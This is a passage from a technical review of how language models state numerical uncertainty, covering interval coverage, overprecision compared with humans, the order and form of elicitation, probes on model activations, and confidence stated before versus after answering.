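The starting point $I$ cancels out, so it doesn't matter which slice the model sees. If the true values really follow the distribution $F$, coverage should equal $b$ times the nominal level. (The paper's appendix divides by $b$ at this step instead of multiplying, which is a slip. It would put more than 100% of the probability inside the range whenever $b$ is smaller than the nominal level.)

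For example, if $b$ is 0.65, the slice might run from the 20th to the 85th percentile. A 90% range leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, which is 3.25 percentage points of the full distribution. It therefore runs from the 23.25th to the 81.75th percentile and contains 58.5% of the probability, which is 0.65 times 90%.

GPT-4o mini's results on FermiEval allow a rough test. A $b$ of about 0.654 best fits its three coverage figures. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler explanation, in which the model's beliefs follow a normal distribution that is too narrow by a constant factor, chosen to match coverage at the 90% level.

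| Nominal level | Observed coverage | Implied $b$ | Slice theory, $b = 0.654$ | Normal distribution, too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.70 | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 0.62 | 62% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 0.65 | 65% | 84% |

The slice theory fits the data far better than the narrow normal distribution, which predicts that coverage rises steeply with the confidence level. But a constant coverage of 62% fits slightly better than the slice theory. The slice theory predicts a rise of only six points between the 90% and 99% levels, and with 500 test questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about two points, so these data can hardly distinguish the theory from the idea that GPT-4o mini ignores the level.

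The theory fails the harder test of the lower levels that Bahaj and colleagues used. Since $b$ can't be larger than 1, a 60% range should contain the true value at most 60% of the time, but GPT-4o mini's 60% ranges on MMLU contained it 68.9% of the time. On the medical questions, the coverage of 60.3% at the 95% level implies a $b$ of 0.635, which predicts 38% coverage at the 60% level, but the observed coverage was 60.4%. The theory could fit these results if it also assumed that the model ignores the requested level, but that assumption would explain the flat coverage by itself.

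The theory also implies that a model's best estimates should vary when someone repeats a question. With $b$ at 0.654, the middle of the slice could be anywhere from the 33rd to the 67th percentile of the full distribution. But in most of Lou and Sun's control experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave almost the same estimate 30 times in a row. Although those experiments used different models and questions, one would not expect such consistent estimates if each answer came from a new random slice.

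One finding does support part of the theory. Epstein and colleagues also read GPT-4o mini's token probabilities for the possible exponents and took the most probable ones until they added up to the requested level. At the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, these sets contained the listed answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time. The token probabilities were therefore spread more widely than the model's written ranges, as would be expected if the model left out part of its distribution when writing the ranges. But the token probabilities were not fully accurate either, since the sets at the 99% level contained the answer only 90% of the time.

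The derivation assumes that the true values follow $F$. If the model's distribution is centred on the wrong value, coverage falls even when the model uses the whole distribution. Suppose the hospital's model has a normal distribution for next week's flu patients, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6, and gives the correct 90% range for that distribution, about 40 to 60. If the number of patients is in fact normally distributed with a mean of 56 and the same standard deviation, the range will contain it only 74% of the time. Dividing 74% by 90% would give a $b$ of 0.82, although the model left out none of its distribution.

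Hobor and colleagues found a clear case of ranges centred on the wrong values. On percentages from the NHANES health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. They call this an anchoring bias towards low values, but their question contained no number, so it may simply be a tendency to treat health conditions as rare. Claude Haiku 4.5's coverage of 9.5% would imply that its ranges reflected only a tenth of its distribution, but its estimates were typically off by 90%, so most of its ranges were more likely in the wrong place.

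A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because its centre is off, and the share of misses from each problem probably varies by task. Leban and colleagues classified 72% of the misses in their data-analysis tasks as ranges that were well centred but too narrow, and 27% as the result of a shifted estimate. Widening a range works well when the centre is right, but a range centred far from the true value has to become very wide to include it. Both Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues brought coverage close to the requested level by widening the ranges afterwards. This shows that the shortfall can be corrected, but it doesn't show what caused it.

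### How the pattern resembles human overprecision

The closest parallel between models and people is that both respond weakly to the requested confidence level. Block and Harper's participants gave ranges that contained the true value about 35% of the time, whether they were asked for 50% or 90% ranges. Similarly, GPT-4o mini's coverage stayed the same from 60% to 95%. Newer models resemble people less, since they widen their ranges at higher levels.

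Models also show the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured it by fixing the width of the range and asking for the probability, the reverse of the usual request. They gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, asked for a guess at the age of death, and then asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables gave the correct probability for each guess.

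For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their average probability of being right was 9.6%. As the ranges became wider, and the task therefore easier, the models tended towards underconfidence. This pattern was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six others. Averaged over all widths, the reasoning models were 53.5% confident and right 54.2% of the time, while the others were 66.5% confident and right 52.8% of the time.

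The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it doesn't require a human motive such as pride. If a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, but its confidence falls only from 80% to 60%, it is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 10 points on the hard ones. Michael and colleagues consider this partial adjustment the simplest explanation of the effect in people too.

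The reasoning models' good calibration on fixed ranges recalls another result from studies of people. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were overconfident when they had to produce values for given probabilities, but too cautious when they had to give probabilities for values someone else had chosen. Models may likewise be better at judging a range than at producing one. The evidence is indirect, because only the fixed-range test used lifespans, which are unusually well documented. A stronger test would be to collect a model's 90% ranges, show them to the same model in new conversations without the 90% label, and ask how likely each one is to contain the answer.

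It is much less clear whether people and models give narrow ranges for the same reasons. Mandelkern attributes people's narrow ranges to a conversational habit of giving up some accuracy to be more informative. Models learn from human writing and could have picked up this habit. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it estimated 4.76 million and added an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, without giving a probability for the range. The habit could also explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had lower coverage when the prompt named no level, but so could having seen few examples of wide ranges. Even without the habit, a model would miss too often if its distribution were narrower than its knowledge justified.

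## Asking for the best estimate first, the bounds first, or a whole distribution

A user who asks a model for its uncertainty must choose the form of the answer. The model can give a best estimate and then two bounds, or the bounds and then the estimate. It can also list percentiles, name a type of distribution and its parameters, or give probabilities for values the user has chosen. The form determines which number the model writes first, and that number can influence the later ones.

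### One distribution in five forms

Suppose the hospital's model has a log-normal distribution for next week's flu patients, which means that the logarithm of the number is normally distributed. The median is 50 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.168. If the model reported this distribution faithfully, it would give these answers:

| Form | Answer | First number written | Chance of more than 60 patients, calculated from the answer |
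|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, then 90% range | 50, 38, 66 | Best estimate | 14% |
| 90% range, then best estimate | 38, 66, 50 | Lower bound | 14% |
| 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles | 38, 45, 50, 56, 66 | 5th percentile | 17% |
| Type and parameters | Log-normal, 3.91, 0.168 | Centre | 14% |
| Chances of more than 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 patients | 100%, 91%, 50%, 14%, 2% | Chance for the lowest threshold | 14% |

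An estimate and two bounds don't determine a distribution, so the hospital has to assume a shape. If it treats the bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 66 - \ln 38}{2 \times 1.645} = 0.168.$$

The best estimate helps in choosing the distribution's shape. Here the best estimate of 50 is 1.32 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 1.32 times 50, as expected for a log-normal distribution. A normal distribution with the same bounds would be centred at 52 and give a 17% chance of more than 60 patients.

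Percentiles require fewer assumptions, because the hospital can connect them with straight lines. The 75th percentile is 56 patients and the 95th is 66. Since 60 is four tenths of the way between them, the chance of at most 60 patients is 75% plus four tenths of 20%, or 83%. But the percentiles don't show how far the top 5% extends. With threshold probabilities, the hospital can read the chance for 60 patients directly, but the range is less precise. Connecting these probabilities with straight lines gives a 90% range of about 36 to 68.

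A real model's answers may not agree this well. If it writes 50 first, it may add and subtract a round number to get the bounds. If it writes 38 and 66 first, it may take the midpoint, 52, as its best estimate. If it gives percentiles in ascending order, it already has two low values in its context when it gives the median.

A model that answers with a named distribution writes no bounds, but it can make a large error in the parameters. The first parameter of a log-normal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a model that wrote 50 instead of 3.91 would be forecasting a median of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ patients instead of 50.

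The user chooses the thresholds, which may themselves act as anchors. But the user can ask about each threshold in a separate conversation so that no answer influences another, although the answers may then contradict each other. Users can do the same with bounds, asking for the 5th percentile in one conversation and the 95th in another.

Longer answers also leave more room for formatting errors. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a time-series forecasting benchmark, uses only the median from language models because requests for many quantiles caused formatting errors that persisted after retries. It scores specialised forecasting models on nine quantiles, most of them away from the median, where a calibrated forecast has a lower loss. The researchers note that this puts the language models at a disadvantage.

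### The order in published benchmarks

Researchers have used different orders without comparing them. Hobor and colleagues ask for "value, lower, upper". Qin and Andriushchenko ask for the lower bound, the median and the upper bound in the prompt for the search version of their benchmark. Epstein and colleagues ask for a lower and an upper bound and no best estimate.

Claude Opus 4.5's coverage was 30 points higher in Qin and Andriushchenko's study than in Hobor and colleagues'. This difference is not good evidence of an order effect, because the studies also differed in their questions, nominal levels and background information. GPT-4o mini's coverage varied even more between Bahaj and colleagues' finance and MMLU questions, although the form of request was the same. Qin and Andriushchenko also told models, in the prompt for the version with search, to use "wide intervals" if they found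 no relevant articles.

The meaning of "best estimate" also differs between benchmarks. Qin and Andriushchenko specify the median, while "value" could mean the median, the mean or the most likely value (the mode). For the flu patients, these are 50, 50.7 and 48.6, too close for the choice to matter. They would differ much more if a model's distribution for a start-up's funding were log-normal, with a median of $3.5 million and a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm. The mean would then be $5.8 million and the mode $1.3 million.

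### What a model's distribution is worth

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda and colleagues compared several ways of asking for estimates on the same questions. They calculated 178 statistics from three datasets: 74 from the NHANES health survey, 61 from PitchBook's data on private companies, and 43 from Glassdoor. Nineteen of the statistics describe a whole dataset, such as the average weight of US adults. The rest describe subgroups defined by up to three conditions, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. Each added condition had to change the statistic by at least 5%. Hardly anyone publishes figures for such specific groups, so a model has to estimate them.

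The researchers tested six models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, GPT-4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. They left the smaller Llama model out of their main analysis because it did not follow the instructions about units. They compared the models' errors with those of a simple statistical method given a few randomly chosen people, companies or job adverts from the relevant group. Most models had average errors at least as large as this method's with five examples, and some had much larger ones.

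For o4-mini, the researchers also counted how often its estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from the sample:

| Dataset | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 39.1% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| PitchBook | 60.0% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 38.3% |
| NHANES | 69.9% | 54.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% |

A model that is exactly as useful as the sample should win half the time. By this measure, o4-mini was as useful as a sample of fewer than five job adverts, about ten companies, or between ten and twenty people in the health survey. The common summary that a model's distribution is as useful as about five examples therefore hides large differences between subjects.

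This comparison also suggests how wide the distributions should be. If individual values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A model that states a standard deviation of $s$ for a group's average is therefore claiming to know as much as a sample of

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

Suppose people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, and a model estimates a group's average weight with a standard deviation of 2.5 kg. This implies that the estimate is as precise as the average of a sample of 64 people. If the model's estimates are only as good as the average of a sample of 15, the standard deviation it gives should be about 5.2 kg.

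Many of the distributions were too narrow, most clearly for PitchBook. Even for the best models, an interval had to extend three of the model's own standard deviations on either side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution. The models also tended to overestimate, with more than a quarter of the true values falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions. Hobor and colleagues found the opposite error in percentages from NHANES, so neither tendency is general.

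A distribution that is poor by itself can still be useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine o4-mini's distributions with samples. With five examples in the sample, the combination was closer to the truth than the sample alone on 72% to 77% of questions, depending on the dataset. With 30, it was closer on 46% to 57%, so by then the model's distribution added little.

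### Three prompts with similar results

Renda and colleagues then tested three ways of eliciting the distributions from o4-mini and GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt asked for a type of distribution and its parameters. The "quantile" prompt asked for a type and the five percentiles in the table above, in ascending order. The "mean-variance" prompt asked for a best guess and then a standard deviation. In the abstract, they mention modest improvements depending on the elicitation method, but in the section on these tests they conclude that none of the changes had a consequential effect.

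This is some evidence that the form matters less than the model's knowledge of the subject. It is much weaker evidence about order, because all three prompts asked for reasoning before the final answer. In the direct prompt, this reasoning had to cover the range in which the model expected the value to fall, so the model probably wrote a range before its final answer, which began with the centre of the distribution. With the quantile prompt, the model had to give its percentiles in the reasoning and again in the final answer, and it could have started with the median in the reasoning.

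The prompts also contained numbers that may have acted as anchors. The direct prompt gave 0.2 to 1.0 as typical values for the spread of a log-normal distribution. With a spread of 0.2, the 95th percentile is about 1.9 times the 5th, and with a spread of 1.0, it is about 27 times. The distribution for the flu patients has a spread of 0.168, just below this range. The quantile prompt instead included worked examples, such as home prices with a 5th percentile of 280 and a 95th of 680 (in thousands of dollars).

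The choice of score could also have affected the comparison. Renda and colleagues measured the absolute error of each distribution's mode. If a log-normal distribution has a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5 and its median is exactly right, its mode is 22% too low. A prompt that led models to choose log-normal distributions more often could therefore look less accurate, even if the medians were equally good.

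### Several candidates with weights

The five weighted estimates that Jhang requested fall between a single estimate and a full distribution. Asked for a single answer, GPT-6.1 gave a 2% chance that Tomasz, the keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for five candidates in a separate call, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer.

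*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) warns against comparing this method with experiments in which people make an estimate, wait, and make another. Those estimates are relatively independent, whereas a model writes its five candidates in one reply, so each can depend on the ones before it. The 5% at the end of GPT-6.1's list may reflect real uncertainty or only continue a rising series.

In a later experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for them increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that called for Bayes' rule and by 2.05 points on problems that described the same facts in positive or negative terms. It also increased the difference between the answers to the positive and negative versions by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of averaging the same five candidates equally changed each figure by less than 0.07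 points, so the request for weights must have changed the candidates themselves.

This is direct evidence that the form of a request can change a model's estimates, in this case for the worse. But the models could calculate the answers to these problems, and asking for a short calculation nearly eliminated the errors. Asking for five weighted candidates may do less harm, or even help, when the answer is truly uncertain.

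### The missing test of order

No published experiment appears to have randomised whether a language model gives its best estimate before or after its bounds. Jhang came closest, with a format in which the model gives a single estimate and then five weighted candidates in non-decreasing order, but did not compare it with a format that puts the single estimate last. Mandel and colleagues found that order had little effect on the width of people's ranges, but their experiments can't replace a test on language models, because people don't produce their answers token by token.

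There is a theoretical reason to expect an effect. Epstein and colleagues define a "tunnel index" for a model that writes reasoning $R$ before its answer $Y$ to a question $X$:

$$\text{TI} = H(Y \mid X) - \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[H(Y \mid X, R)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The index is the amount of uncertainty that disappears, on average, once the model has written its reasoning. They report no measurements of it, but the same idea applies to a written best estimate.

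Suppose the hospital's model gives a best estimate of 45, 50 or 55 patients, each in a third of runs, and then sets its bounds using a normal distribution around that estimate with a standard deviation of 5. Each 90% range is about 16 patients wide. But the estimates vary between runs, with a variance of about 17. Adding this to the variance of 25 within each run gives a total standard deviation of about 6.5, so a 90% range should be about 21 patients wide. The model's ranges are too narrow because it sets each one as if the estimate it has just written were certain.

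Asking for the bounds first might not solve this problem, because the model would then commit to a lower bound before writing the upper one. The effect should be small when a model gives nearly the same estimate every time, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o did in most of Lou and Sun's control experiments.

A good test would ask the same models the same questions in both orders, in separate conversations and at the same nominal confidence level. Researchers should turn reasoning off where possible, because a model that reasons first may settle on an estimate before it writes any of the numbers. With 1,000 questions, the test could detect fairly small effects. If the order changed whether the range contained the true value on 20% of the questions, the difference in coverage would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Researchers should also compare interval scores and the errors of the best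 estimates, because one order could improve the bounds but make the estimates worse.

Researchers could also test directly whether the bounds depend on the written estimate. With an open model, they can begin the reply with "Best estimate: 45" or "Best estimate: 55" and let the model continue. If the bounds were about ten patients higher in the second case, the model would be building its range around whatever number came first.

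### Quantiles without written numbers

With access to a model's internals, researchers can avoid written bounds altogether. Epstein and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini's token probabilities for powers of ten. The resulting sets had higher coverage than the model's written ranges, but their interval scores were not always better:

| Nominal level | Interval score, written range | Interval score, token probabilities |
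|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Lower scores are better, so at the 90% level the extra width worsened the score more than the additional hits improved it. One reason may be that the most probable exponents are not always next to each other. If they are 3, 4 and 9, the scored range runs from $10^3$ to $10^9$ and includes several exponents to which the model gave low probability. The method also depends on the answer being a short whole number. The first token isn't enough for longer numbers, because 50 and 500 may both begin with the token "5".

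Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a way to handle longer numbers. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and recorded its internal activations at the last token, before it had written any of the next number. A small neural network, called a probe, used the activations from the last eight layers to predict seven quantiles of the answers Llama would give, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. For each quantile, one part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts the value on that scale, so that large numbers don't dominate the training.

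To train the probe, the researchers used about 66,000 artificial series and sampled 100 continuations of each from Llama. For a quantile level $\tau$, a predicted value $\hat{q}$ and a sampled answer $y$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(\tau(y-\hat{q}),\ (1-\tau)(\hat{q}-y)\bigr).$$

For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 when a sample is one unit above the prediction and 0.05 when it is one unit below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the samples are above the prediction. The same logic determines the best bounds under the interval score.

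The probe's 90% ranges contained 90.5% to 91.3% of Llama's sampled answers on artificial series of different scales. Llama's activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the spread of its possible answers before it writes a digit. A related probe for single estimates predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples, with less computation.

The probe calculates every quantile from the same activations, so its upper bound can't depend on a lower bound or best estimate written earlier. But numbers in the prompt do affect those activations, and Piskorz and colleagues did not test whether an irrelevant number would shift the quantiles. They trained the probe to match Llama's own answers, so it would probably reproduce any anchoring in those answers.

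For the same reason, the 90.5% to 91.3% coverage is not comparable to the figures for written ranges. It measures how well the probe predicts Llama's answers, not how often the probe's ranges contain the true value. If Llama's answers cluster around the wrong number, an accurate probe will give a narrow range around that number.

The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, such as records of births and airline passengers. When they trained the probe on other series from the same datasets, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of Llama's answers. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets left out of training and to 67.7% when they trained the probe only on artificial series. Each language model also needs its own probe.

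*Revealing economic facts*, published by the Bank of England, trains a simple linear model on a language model's internal activations to predict true economic and financial figures rather than the language model's answers. The linear model's estimates were often more accurate than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics, but they were single values without ranges. A probe trained on true values in the same way to predict quantiles could correct some of the language model's errors, and researchers could check its coverage against the true values.

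## Stating confidence before or after the answer

A model asked how confident it is before it answers a question has to estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, while a model asked afterwards has to estimate how likely a particular answer is to be right. Both estimates are percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

### Two probabilities for one problem

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as conditional probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's written reasoning and $\hat{y}$ its answer, with $c = 1$ if the answer is right. Then

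$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}).$$

Giving an answer should not raise or lower a well-calibrated model's confidence on average. For example, suppose a model solves a maths problem in 60% of its attempts, so its confidence before answering should be 60%. In six attempts out of ten its working looks sound, and 80% of those answers are right. In the other four it looks shaky, and 30% are right. Its confidence after answering should therefore be 80% or 30%, depending on how the working looks. The average is $0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 60\%$, the same as before.

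Seeing the answer should improve the forecast, though. In this example, it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.18. The calibration error is zero both times, because the initial 60% forecast is also perfectly calibrated. The benefit of waiting should therefore appear in the Brier score and in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If calibration also improves, the model must have been miscalibrated before it saw the answer.

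### Training a model to state both

CALIBER trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model attempts each problem several times. If six of eight attempts are right, the target for the earlier confidence is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the later confidence is 1 in the six right attempts and 0 in the two wrong ones. For a stated confidence $p$ and a target $t$, the model gets a reward of $1-(p-t)^2$. It also gets a reward for being right, because otherwise it could get a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

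Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems, and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that ask for confidence only once. The table shows results on 1,000 other maths problems.

| Method | Confidence scored | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | Before | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
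| COREA-lite | After | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | After | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | After | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For the smaller model, CALIBER had half the calibration error of the best alternative. For the larger one, its error was only 0.001 lower than CoCA-lite's, a negligible difference, but CoCA-lite's AUROC was close to chance. CoCA-lite seems to have given nearly the same confidence to every problem.

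Finlay and colleagues scored only CALIBER's later confidence, so these results don't show whether it is better than the earlier one. Comparing CoCA-lite with COREA-lite is more useful. Both use the share of correct attempts as their target, but CoCA-lite states its confidence before reasoning and COREA-lite after answering. On maths, stating confidence after the answer greatly improved AUROC but not calibration, as one would expect if the answer adds information. The comparison may still be unfair to the earlier confidence, because Finlay and colleagues found that it can collapse to a handful of values early in training. They prevented this in CALIBER by training the earlier confidence alone at first.

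To test whether the targets matter, a further experiment swapped them, so that the later confidence had to predict the share of correct attempts. On three sets of unfamiliar questions, the swapped version had a higher calibration error for both models. The larger model's error on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with the normal ones. On the original maths problems, however, the smaller model did slightly better with swapped targets. Training schedules may explain part of the larger model's result, because the swapped version began with 400 steps of preliminary training, whereas CALIBER used only 100 for that model.

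### The same models before and after answering

Most users can't retrain a model, so the effect of asking at a different time matters more to them. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. In the first prompt, Kale told each model not to solve the problem and to reply only with the probability that it would succeed. The model then answered the question in a second prompt and, in a third, estimated how likely its answer was to be right. The questions came from nine datasets covering facts, logic and maths.

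| Model and questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

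Confidence stated after the answer was usually better, but not by much. For the open models, the calibration error fell in 14 of 15 comparisons and AUROC rose in all 15, each by about 0.04 on average. The only large improvement was in Claude's AUROC on maths. The confidence it stated beforehand was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, perhaps because it had to judge them without working through them. On logic, Claude's AUROC fell, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

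These calibration errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a sample. A model that was right on 95% of school maths problems and always stated 95% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would appear overconfident by 30 points in a sample where only 65% of its answers were right. AUROC does not have this problem, because it does not depend on the proportion of right answers.

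Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are less consistent. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents acting in an environment. All eight judged the outcome more accurately after the task than before it, but they also became more confident, and their calibration errors afterwards ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant.

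More information can't make a forecast worse on average if the forecaster uses it correctly, so agents that forecast worse after doing the work than before it must be misreading their own work. Finished work may look convincing even when it contains a mistake. Consistent with this, Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs instead of asking for an ordinary assessment.

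### The cost of waiting

Kale estimates that asking for confidence after the answer takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as asking beforehand, because the model has to write the answer first. If the user wants the answer anyway, the only extra computation is for the confidence question. The difference matters when the confidence is used to decide whether the model should attempt the problem or send it to a stronger model or a person.

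Suppose a system asks for confidence beforehand on every question, and then answers and asks again only when the first confidence is high enough. If asking beforehand costs 1 unit, answering and asking afterwards costs $k$ units, and the system rejects a share $r$ of the questions, the average cost is $1 + k(1-r)$. Answering everything costs $k$. The early check therefore saves computation only if

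$$r > \frac{1}{k}.$$

With $k = 2.4$, the system has to reject more than 42% of the questions. For long agentic tasks with $k = 100$, rejecting more than 1% is enough. Even a weak forecast made before the task can then be useful, provided that the system doesn't reject too many tasks the agent would have completed.

With access to a model's internals, some of the accuracy of a confidence estimate made after the answer can be obtained before the model answers. Kale trained a linear predictor to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's internal activations after answering, then trained a second predictor to reproduce those estimates from the activations before answering. On logic questions, the second predictor's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a predictor trained directly on the pre-answer activations and 0.72 for the first predictor. The gain on maths was only about 0.02,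 and predictors trained on one kind of question did not reliably work on another.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Confidence stated after the answer may be too high partly because the answer appears in the conversation as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice MMLU questions. They inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as a percentage, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and as the token probability of "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

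All three measures were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points. Confidence in the four options totaled about 198–315% when they appeared as the model's answers and 135–243% when they appeared in the user's message. Only one option can be right, so confidence based on the options themselves should total 100%. GPT-5.2 also gave higher confidence to answers presented as its own, by 8 to 22 points.

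A total above 100% can still be reasonable. The four figures come from separate conversations, and in each one the model appears to have chosen a different option. If a model is right 80% of the time and treats its apparent choice as real, it could reasonably state 80% in all four, for a total of 320%. The experiment shows that models rely on which option they appear to have chosen, which was misleading here because the researchers had chosen the answers. It doesn't show that models would be equally overconfident in answers they had really chosen.

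The wording may also have contributed. In the percentage prompt, the model judged "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only who gives the answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On MMLU this was almost certain to improve calibration, because three quarters of the inserted answers were wrong, so any reduction in confidence would have helped. Their tests without answer options are better evidence. In those tests, the change reduced the average calibration error by 0.08 to 0.14 on school maths problems and by 0.06 to 0.18 on an open-ended version of MMLU, depending on the measure. But because the change works by lowering confidence, it could worsen calibration where a model is already underconfident. Michael and colleagues found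 that most of their models were underconfident on science questions and on reading passages from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

Asking for confidence after the answer helps only if the model takes the answer into account. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes overconfidence partly to models not doing this. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models by comparing the confidence given to sampled answers with the same meaning and with different meanings. On a scale where 0 means that a change of meaning made no difference to confidence, stated percentages scored 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about less well-known people and things. The token probability of "true" depended much more on the answer's meaning,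 scoring 0.18 and 0.25 on the same datasets.

A model's confidence after answering can score well on calibration and AUROC even if it only estimates how hard the question is. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a right answer was spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a forecaster that knew this chance for each question but never looked at the answer. The forecaster had a calibration error of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A user could have requested the same kind of estimate before the answer, with less computation.

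In another test, Kim and Kang supplied answers without telling the models their source. The models' confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct reference answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer. On questions they had got wrong, it was 4.4 points higher for their own answer than for another model's wrong answer. With no labels to cause it, this preference may only mean that a model still finds its original answer plausible. Spelling had a larger effect than either of these. On trivia questions, confidence was 11.4 points higher for the reference form of a correct answer than for an alternative form that was also correct.

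### The text before a fixed answer

Researchers who compare stated confidence with token probabilities face another problem, because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured this effect in all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. For each question, they fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was right, then measured the answer's token probability after different texts. One text was little more than the question, and another was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was right.

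When the text was little more than the question, the average absolute difference between the calibration errors of the two kinds of confidence was 0.304. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by 0.287. It also changed which method had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations, although the answers and stated confidence were identical.

| Confidence measure | Average calibration error | Average AUROC |
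|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Calibration improved in some combinations and worsened in others, so most of the change cancels out in the averages. The average token probability was 0.15 after the question and 0.73 after the original prompt. The higher figure is closer to the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time, but further from that of a model that is right 30% of the time. AUROC changed more consistently. The original prompt made token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones in all 20 combinations, and it raised their average AUROC from well below that of stated confidence to slightly above it.

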